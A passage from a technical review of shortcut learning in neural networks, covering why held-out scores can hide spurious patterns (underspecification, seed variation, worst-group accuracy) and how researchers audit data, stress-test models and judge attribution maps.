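| Clothing (3.9) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 99.97% | 50.48% |

Held-out accuracy was near perfect in every row, but the networks had learned the intended half only when the other half was harder. Difficulty also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a white patch whose position reveals the label. A fully connected network can use the patch, but a network that processes each part of the image separately and ignores its location cannot.

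LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that an easy feature can hold back a harder one. In their data, the label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ from each other. Neither input predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a small share of examples. Early in training, both features grow by a similar percentage at each step, but the shortcut gets a much larger initial push. As in the worked example, the typical examples soon have large margins and stop contributing to the gradient, which removes most of the pressure to learn the intended rule.

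If counterexamples are rare enough, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on the typical examples and to 0% on the counterexamples. This holds even with enough data for the network to learn the intended rule if there were no shortcut. In a simulation with 100 inputs, the intended rule stayed suppressed when 10% of the examples were counterexamples. With a larger share, some units eventually learned the rule, while others kept the shortcut. The linear model above needed only 10% counterexamples because its intended feature was so easy to learn.

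Simplicity itself may not be the cause. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more study of how networks change during training, notes that networks tend to learn averages first, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and only later more complex statistics. But it also suggests that networks may learn whatever patterns are most frequent, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in nature or in the data people collect. The experiments with two-part images are evidence against frequency as a complete explanation, because both halves predicted the label equally often.

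### Average accuracy and the worst group

A few counterexamples have little effect on average accuracy, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy. They group the test cases by label and spurious feature, measure accuracy in each group, and report the lowest. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard benchmark, Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network could misclassify all 56 and still be right on 98.8% of the training set.

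Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group. The network must have fitted the rare training images in a way that did not carry over to new ones. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) provides more direct evidence. When Kumar applied a fixed disturbance to the training inputs of a fully trained network, its predictions flipped far more often on counterexamples than on the other images. This suggests that the network classifies typical images by a shared rule and counterexamples by details specific to each one.

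Stopping training early sharply reduced worst-group accuracy, to 6.7%, while average accuracy was still 93.8%. This fits the theory, in which the network learns the background first and deals with the exceptions later. A strong penalty on large weights, another common precaution against overfitting, also reduced worst-group accuracy, to 21.3%. Both measures limit memorising, but under ordinary training neither does much to make the network learn the birds instead.

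A network can also learn a spurious link from very few examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a handful of images of one class in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. With some patterns, one to three marked images were enough for the network to associate the pattern with that class. Adding the pattern to new images then noticeably raised the predicted probability of the class for many of them, while accuracy on unmarked images hardly changed. Patterns spread over the whole image had stronger effects than small ones, which fits the result on object size. Although the pattern was rare, it never appeared with any other class, so the training data contained no counterexamples to the link.

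### When a shortcut improves the score

In some data the shortcut adds real information. Chest X-rays can be ambiguous, and in the pneumonia case knowing the hospital improved the guess. The best possible predictor for the training distribution then uses the shortcut, so a perfect training method would learn it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regression, some reliance on a spurious feature can reduce the test loss as long as the distribution stays the same.

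In other data the intended feature is enough to determine the label, as shape is for the stars and moons and the bird is in Waterbirds. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss without using the shortcut. Puli and colleagues focus on this case and attribute reliance on the shortcut to the inductive bias of ordinary training, which allows very unequal margins as long as every example is classified correctly. They prove that in their linear data, when examples outnumber inputs, a model with the same margin on every example must rely on the intended feature alone. Changing the loss could therefore help without changing the data. In practice this case is harder to separate from those where the shortcut adds information, because a network that recognises birds imperfectly can still improve its predictions by using the background.

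More training data can favor the intended rule over a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. The total length is L + N × D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example caused by the rule's imperfect predictions. A simple shortcut has a small L and a larger D. Suppose the intended rule takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.3 bits per example. The shortcut gives the shorter description below 3,000 examples, and the intended rule gives the shorter one above 3,000.

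If a complex shortcut improves on the intended rule, the same formula predicts a second switch, this time away from the intended feature. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on handwritten digits, with colour as the simple shortcut and a set of watermarks as the complex one. The dataset sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. With the watermarks, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at an intermediate amount of data and then fell. The theory assumes that each rule uses a separate feature, but real networks often mix several. It may therefore predict the switches less well on ordinary data. Still, it gives a good reason not to expect more data from the same source to remove every shortcut.

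### Model size, pretraining and learning rate

Making a network larger can make it rely more on a shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that increasing a network's size well beyond what it needed to fit the training set could raise average accuracy while increasing errors on minority groups. They argue that training favours solutions that memorise fewer examples. If the shortcut is less noisy than the intended feature, a network that uses it needs to memorise only the examples where the shortcut fails. The effect depends on how rare those examples are and how noisy the features are, so it does not occur in every large network.

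Newer evidence on size is mixed. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images to text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion weights. Across the whole collection, larger models had better worst-group accuracy on a test with one spurious feature (rank correlation 0.48). On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model, the correlation was close to zero (0.05). In comparisons that changed only the size, the larger models' worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average, but it rose in nearly as many comparisons as it fell, so it is safer to conclude that size does not reliably help on this test than that it does harm. The largest of these models is also much smaller than the Google network that relied mostly on shape.

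The training data mattered more consistently. The amount of data still correlated with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.41). Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on this measure, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone. That seems too strong because the averages cover different models, although their comparisons of matched models also suggest that filtering helps.

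Pretraining on a broader dataset could help by making the intended feature easier to use. In Marty and colleagues' terms, it reduces the number of bits needed to describe the intended rule, so a network can switch to that rule with less data. But pretraining may not be enough, since Hermann and colleagues found that networks already trained on ImageNet were still sensitive to how available the background was in Waterbirds.

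A larger learning rate often reduces reliance on shortcuts. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found this across several datasets and types of network in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Their explanation is that large steps quickly make the network confident, so its mistakes on counterexamples produce a very large loss. The same happens in the worked example, where counterexamples are a tenth of the data. After one step, they account for more than 99.99% of the loss at a learning rate of 1, but about 11% at a rate of 0.01. Barsbey and colleagues say that their explanation is not yet complete. A rate that is too large also makes training break down.

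The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects whether a network relies on a shortcut. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a faster method that developers have recently adopted for training some language models. In their simplified analysis, gradient descent learns features one after another, starting with the strongest, while Muon learns them all at the same rate. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits with one extra pixel that revealed the correct answer, and tested them on digits without it. Gradient descent was more accurate when the training pixel was faint, because it learned the digit's shape first. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because gradient descent then learned the pixel first. A developer who doesn't know which shortcuts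 the data contain, or how strong they are, therefore can't tell in advance which method is safer.

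## Why can a good test score hide a wrong pattern?

Several rules can get nearly the same held-out score, so you can't tell from the score alone which one a network has learned. Philosophers described a general form of this problem long before anyone built a learned system.

### Induction and the choice of a pattern

People constantly use cases they have seen to draw conclusions about cases they haven't. In Henderson's example from *The Problem of Induction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), loaves that look a certain way have been nourishing so far, so we expect the next one to be nourishing too. In 1739 David Hume asked what could justify this step. The entry presents his answer as a dilemma. Pure logic can't justify the step, because the next loaf could be poisonous without contradiction. An argument from experience can't either, because it would have to assume that the future will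 resemble the past, which is what needs justifying.

In 1955 Nelson Goodman posed what he called the new riddle of induction, which Cameron Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects to machine learning. Let "grue" mean green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colours after that date. Someone who is certain that past patterns will continue still has to decide which pattern that is.

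Calling "green" simpler than "grue" does not settle which to prefer, because what counts as simple depends on the language, as Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Let "bleen" mean blue before the date and green after it. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", an emerald that stays green is grue until the date and bleen afterwards, which sounds more complicated than an emerald that stays grue. The design of a neural network has a similar effect, because it makes some rules easier to express than others.

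In the stars-and-moons data, a held-out test with the original layout can't distinguish "go by shape" from "go by location", just as examining more emeralds before the date can't distinguish green from grue. But unlike Goodman's observer, who can't see an emerald from the future, the designers can often create the changed conditions today, if they know which change to try.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer expressed this kind of doubt mathematically in the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a daily bowl of oatmeal. Each morning, a learning method predicts whether the bowl will be tasty, using only the record of earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. A method that always predicts "tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake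 in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. The same count holds for all 128 possible methods, including one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far, so every method is wrong half the time on average over the eight histories.

Wolpert's conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average depends on giving all eight histories the same weight. That amounts to assuming that each day is an independent toss of a fair coin, which nobody can learn to predict. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to accept that assumption. Without it, they keep the weaker claim that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Data alone therefore never determine a rule, and every such method needs an inductive bias.

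Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this does not leave learning without justification, because many standard methods take a second input besides the data. This input is a model, which here means a set of candidate rules that the user considers worth trying. Suppose that the method picks the candidate with the fewest errors on n training examples, drawn independently from one distribution. On average, its error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

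√(ln K / (2n))

where K is the number of candidates. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. A method that picks the candidate with the most training errors comes equally close to the worst candidate. So there is a good reason to prefer the first method, relative to the chosen set. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) still holds that there is no a priori basis for such preferences. Both positions can be right, since the guarantee begins only after someone has chosen the candidates.

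Like the bound for held-out tests, the guarantee no longer applies after a distribution shift. It also doesn't justify the choice of candidates. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that people usually defend an inductive bias by pointing to problems where it has worked before. That defense is Hume's circle, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that their account does not escape it. They also concede that their account fits deep learning less well, because the method and the model are hard to separate there. A neural network can represent enough rules to fit even random labels. Its effective bias comes largely from the network's design and the way gradient descent searches, and nobody has written that bias down as a list of assumptions to check.

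### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. This matters when those predictors behave differently in use. Even if one of them relies on the intended feature, nothing ensures that training will return it, because the procedure distinguishes between them only by their scores.

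D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the shortcut improves the score, such as relying on surgical ink that reflects a doctor's judgement. If the training data reward a shortcut, every network trained in the same way should have roughly the same fault, whereas the faults may differ if the data leave the choice open. Researchers can therefore tell the two cases apart by repeating the training.

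Their simplest example has no neural network in it. A standard model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference and nothing else about β and D. The table works through two pairs of values that give the same early growth.

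| | β = 0.4, D = 5 | β = 0.25, D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate at the start | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Daily growth rate when 90% are still susceptible | 0.16 | 0.175 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | 15% | 48% |
| Share infected by the end | 80% | 99% |

The peak follows from R = βD, the number of people each early case infects. R is 2 for the first pair and 5 for the second. If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the share infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R. A health service would need about three times as many hospital beds for the second pair, assuming the same proportion of infected people need one.

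If a forecaster held back some of the early days as a test, both versions would pass. More early data would not help much either, because the curves separate only as the supply of susceptible people runs down. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the arbitrary starting value of D. Resolving the ambiguity takes knowledge from outside the case counts, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

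### Networks that differ only by chance

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in systems of the time. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so anyone comparing them on that test would have treated them as interchangeable.

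The networks' accuracy varied much more on distorted versions of the same images. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy was 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times the spread on ordinary images. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would do on distorted ones. Networks that did well on one kind of distortion also did not reliably do well on another, so the seeds didn't simply make some networks better overall.

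A larger network, first trained on 300 million other images, was more robust and scored 55.5% on the pixelated images. Its spread on those images was only 0.8 points, but it was 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast, compared with 0.09 on ordinary images. More data and a bigger network raised the scores, but the scores still depended on chance.

The medical example used ten classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. They differed only in their random starting weights for the final stage of training. Their scores varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them had almost the same calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual results) on each of the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar-camera test had only 287 images,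 but a comparison that allowed for the sample sizes still favoured a real difference (one-sided p = 0.007).

Underspecification also affects simple linear models. Genetic risk scores add up the effects of many genetic variants, and variants that people tend to inherit together carry almost the same information. Researchers usually keep one variant from each cluster of these, and the choice hardly affects accuracy in the original population. D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, to build 1,000 scores for predicting eye pressure, each using different variants from the clusters. The scores did about equally well on British participants but varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. A standard method of choosing variants did slightly better than random choice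 in the British group and no better in the non-British group.

These experiments explain why networks with equal scores differ, but not all of the fall in accuracy after a shift. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs showing objects in unusual positions and settings, the fifty networks averaged 25.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Since every seed did about equally badly, nearly all of that poor result must have come from something the networks shared, such as their training data or the tendency to use easily available features.

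Changing the seed also gives a conservative estimate of how many rules fit the data, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, because it reveals only the rules that ordinary training happens to reach. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) searched more actively by training several models at once and penalising them for responding to the same features. On questions about photographs, this produced three models that agreed on most of the training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the pictures. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, a designer cannot tell from a held-out score which model will do best after a shift. They also point out that the assumptions needed depend on the task. Shape should usually matter more than colour for recognising birds, but the reverse may be sensible for traffic signs.

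### Accuracy on the line

There is also substantial evidence that test scores help predict which models will do well in new conditions. In 2021 a team led by John Miller found that, on many standard tests, models that were more accurate before a distribution shift were also more accurate after it. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the models fell close to a straight line, so researchers call the pattern "accuracy on the line". If the pattern holds, a buyer can pick the model with the best ordinary score and expect it to be among the best in new conditions too. Many researchers also took it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

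This is consistent with the seed experiments. The line appears when weak and strong models are compared together, and a much better model tends to be better at most things. The fifty ResNet-50 networks differed by only a few tenths of a point on the ordinary test, too little for a general trend to separate them. The line also shows only which models do better than others, so every model on it may still lose a lot of accuracy.

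Other studies found exceptions. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a curved relationship between a model's accuracy on majority and minority groups. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) tested a more varied collection of models and found that, on some real datasets, those with better ordinary scores did worse after the shift. Both studies used predefined groups or datasets, so they don't show how many exceptions exist within datasets where the overall linear fit looks good.

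### Subsets that the average hides

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such exceptions. Their method, OODSelect, trains hundreds or thousands of varied models on data from one set of conditions and records which examples from the new conditions each model gets right. It then searches for a subset of the new examples on which the models that score best under the original conditions do worst. The researchers measured the result on models not used in the search.

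The clearest case involved models that decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The researchers trained 1,800 models on four X-ray collections and tested them on a fifth. Over all 71,433 new images, models that were more accurate on the original collections also tended to be more accurate on the new one (a correlation of 0.86), a pattern called accuracy on the line. But on a subset of 55,000 new images, more than three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that scored better on the original collections tended to score worse.

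A higher average score can hide worse results for most patients. Suppose model A beats model B in the original hospital. In the new hospital, A gets 70% right on three quarters of the patients, where B gets 72%. On the remaining quarter, A gets 90% and B gets 70%. A wins overall by 75% to 71.5%, although B would have been the better choice for the larger group.

Salaudeen and colleagues applied the method to several standard datasets. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

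| Task | What changed | New examples | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormality in chest X-rays | Hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic online comments | Groups mentioned | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Everyday objects | Source of photographs | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wild animals | Camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches | Artistic style | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

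*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from the researchers' own department, MIT EECS, makes the stronger claim that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. The published correlations show a tendency across many models, and a correlation of −0.60 allows many exceptions, so a hospital shouldn't infer that the top-scoring model is the worst one for most of its patients.

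Several checks count against the objection that a search through tens of thousands of images will always find a bad subset. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the search was not just collecting hard cases. The X-ray result also held when the search used one family of network designs and the measurement used another, although its strength changed. For sketches, the search found only a small subset, which is further evidence that it doesn't succeed everywhere.

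Shortcuts may not cause all of these reversals. On the X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest. A shortcut could explain this, but so could inconsistent labeling. If two hospitals label borderline images differently, a model that has learned the first hospital's convention more exactly will also appear to make more mistakes at the second. Most of the datasets don't include enough information about the examples to determine what the subsets have in common. The result is still a strong reason not to treat accuracy on the line as evidence that shortcuts are rare.

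Models that match images to text did not show the reversal when used without further training. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the models may already have been trained on these public datasets, or both sets of conditions may differ equally from their training data.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) found a related weakness in methods that try to estimate a model's accuracy after a shift without new labels. These methods fail on datasets whose subgroups carry a strong spurious correlation, but not on subgroups without one. Their estimates are therefore least dependable when a user would most want a warning.

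### Language models trained more than once

Few researchers can afford to train a large language model repeatedly, so most evidence of how much chance affects language models comes from small ones. In one of the 2020 experiments, D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained five versions of BERT, an early Google language model with 340 million weights, and fine-tuned each version twenty times. All the resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on a task that requires working out whom a pronoun refers to. They differed much more in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about professions. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

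van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, made a broader comparison possible by releasing 45 new pre-training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models. With five existing runs, this gave ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was mostly stable. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size, and both had suffered sudden jumps in the loss during training.

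The individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models trained from different seeds by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree by chance on a quarter of the questions, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62% of them. Small models guess a lot, so some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, not from different learned patterns. Even so, a user who replaced one model with another of equal accuracy would see many answers change.

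Larger models may settle on more similar predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training, then sharply less alike, and then, except in the smaller models, slowly more alike again. This last change was faster in larger models. The predictions agreed more on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry content. A test made up mostly of common words could therefore miss where models differ most.

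Chance also matters in fine-tuning much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes trying to train a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. When the researchers repeated the same training with three seeds, the test results varied by more than the effect of any change they made to the data or the training recipe. They estimate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 runs of each version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. But all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length. A single run could not have shown that these behaviours were consistent across seeds while the test results varied.

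The strongest recent evidence that models with equal scores can learn different internal patterns comes from *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026). Yang and Park pre-trained 278 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the models could learn the map only from these statements. Their final losses all fell within a 5% band.

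Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. On new questions of the same kind, the median model was right 89% of the time. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and most models were near the bottom of that range. The models that failed on mixed questions had learned the unmixed kind just as well as those that succeeded.

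Pre-training loss was also a poor predictor of which models would do well on mixed questions. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that reached 30% on these questions, about as many as a random choice of 27 models would include. For most models, changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than changing the pre-training seed, so the important differences were present before the models saw the new task.

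The researchers traced these differences to the models' internal maps by changing the maps directly. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying each city's true coordinates raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. They also trained two poor models to imitate a good one. Imitating its internal activity raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. Imitating only its outputs left it at about 7%, even though their predictions on the pre-training text became more like the good model's. Two models can therefore give very similar answers but differ in what they can learn next.

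The experiment used tiny models and a made-up world of cities, which is much tidier than ordinary text. Yang and Park repeated part of it with Pythia models of 160 million and 410 million weights. Copying the internal activity of a strong seed into a weak one also improved these models' performance on unfamiliar questions that required combining two facts, but only when the copying was done in the deeper layers. Fehlauer and colleagues' results give some reason to expect seeds to differ less in larger models, but nobody has published a comparable set of repeated runs for models of the size people now use.

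## How are wrong patterns found and removed?

Held-out scores can hide shortcuts, so researchers look for shortcuts by examining the training data, changing the test cases, or working out which parts of an input influenced an answer. Once they know the cue behind a shortcut, they can try to retrain the network not to rely on it. Most correction methods also need a group label for each example, which records the right answer and whether the cue is present. Few datasets come with such labels, and bad labels can leave a network worse than before.

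### Auditing the data

The search can start before anyone trains a network. *Data AUDIT* (2023) scores each recorded attribute of a medical image dataset on its utility (how much information it gives about the label) and its detectability (how well a network can recover it from the image). An attribute that scores high on both is a candidate shortcut. In the photoacoustic study, for example, the machine was perfectly detectable, and its utility grew with the correlation between machine and disease.

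*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extends the method, under the name G-AUDIT, to other kinds of data. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, researchers from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration tried it on a set of skin images. Image height, image width and year of collection carried the highest risk. In a set of health records, the doctor's specialty carried more risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. An audit like this can rank only recorded attributes, and it doesn't show whether a particular network uses them.

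### Stress tests

A stress test uses cases in which the shortcut and the intended feature lead to different answers. The simplest way to run one is to split an existing test set into groups by correct answer and suspected cue, then report worst-group accuracy, as researchers do with Waterbirds. This requires a label for the cue on every test case, and enough cases in each group to measure accuracy reliably.

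Researchers can also test a system on data that differs from its training data. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, trained sound classifiers on clips that paired a target sound with another sound, such as liquid with a woman speaking. They tested each classifier on target clips with and without the second sound. For liquid, recall (averaged over target and other clips) fell from 0.847 to 0.579 when the speech was missing. It also fell significantly for applause without laughter, birds without wind, and cars without a man speaking, but not for dogs without a clock. The clips with and without the second sound were different recordings, so they may have differed in other ways.

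A matched pair largely avoids this problem because the two inputs differ in only one property. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked a language model with 8 billion weights whether hospital notes showed each of 16 diseases for which gender has no diagnostic relevance. When they changed one gender word and kept the clinical evidence the same, the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. This test doesn't require knowing the right diagnosis, since any change in the answer must come from the changed word.

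### Attribution maps and edited images

All of these stress tests start from a suspected cue. Attribution methods are supposed to help people find one by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. Each unit divides its score among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a score of 5 and received contributions of 8 and 2, it passes back 4 and 1. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. A heatmap can then show which regions scored highest.

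A single map explains only one decision, and it may look sensible if the image doesn't contain the cue. In 2019 a team led by Sebastian Lapuschkin introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which looks for patterns across many maps. It computes a map for every image and groups similar maps into clusters. A person then inspects each cluster to work out what the network was using. Delzer and Bender (2026) illustrate this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* with handwritten digits, where half of the zeros were red and all the remaining digits were white. The maps for the zeros formed two clusters, because the network recognised some zeros by colour and the others by shape. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that pooling maps over a dataset can also hide a cue if the cue changes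 position or appears in only some images.

In counterfactual editing, a generative model alters a photograph as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer, and a person looks at what changed. If the answer switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" when a watermark becomes more opaque and the mouth stays the same, the watermark must have affected the answer. The edited picture has to remain a realistic photograph, because tiny changes that look like random noise can also flip the answer without revealing anything about the features the classifier normally uses.

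### UNMASK, from a proposed cue to a tested one

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the process for text, from proposing cues to correcting the classifier. Its main example is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

A language model reads batches of these pairs without the answers and proposes surface patterns that should not matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation. Another language model checks the code against examples, and faulty code goes back for rewriting. UNMASK then runs the code over the data and keeps patterns that are associated with a particular answer, provided the association also holds in a separate part of the data. It selected ten patterns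 for MNLI.

The classifier may not rely on an association found in the data. UNMASK therefore checks whether the classifier gives the associated answer unusually often on pairs where the pattern is present but that answer is wrong. If it does, GPT-4o rewrites some pairs to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a language model from a different developer checks that the right answer has not changed. UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut if the classifier's probability for the associated answer falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

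Nine of the ten patterns passed this test for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a model of the same type with more extensive pre-training. Those that passed included known shortcuts such as negation and words shared by both sentences. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, failed for both models. In the data it multiplied the odds of its associated answer by ten, so a check of the data alone would have wrongly flagged it.

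Rewriting a sentence can change more than the pattern being tested, and when several patterns occurred together, GPT-4o removed them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right answer. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on reviews, where words of praise or complaint are legitimate evidence, and it correctly confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. However, the edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so other words presumably supplied the same evidence, which makes this result weaker support for UNMASK.

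### How far to trust an explanation

Attribution maps are well regarded partly because Lapuschkin's team used one method, LRP, in 2019 to discover that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attribution map that highlights a watermark is good evidence that the network relies on it. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions, with the watermark on 80% of dog images and 20% of cat images, on half of the images of each animal, or on no images.

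Networks trained under the first condition did learn to use the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the animal. But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark under every condition, even for networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, compared with at most 3% for whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps. The horse classifier probably did rely on its watermark, but the map is much weaker evidence of this than an edit Lapuschkin's team made. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car, the classifier called it a horse.

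Maps can also miss a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays in which a hospital tag marked the youngest group. The maps highlighted the tag when the X-ray contained one, but showed little sign of the shortcut on X-rays without it. They also did not reliably show when a network relied on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

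In the same study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When nobody had warned them about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier that used one was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three explanation methods. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, only one method brought the median down to 2. That method measures how strongly a network responds to concepts the user names, so the user has to think of the right one.

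Some shortcuts would be hard to see on any map of the image regions that influenced a network's output. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't identify the features involved, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025). Errors can also come from a missing cue. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to associate a red patch with sheep, and it often mistook sheep for cows when the patch was absent. The map for one such error mainly highlighted the sheep. The researchers found the patch by tracing the error back to the training images that had most influenced it.

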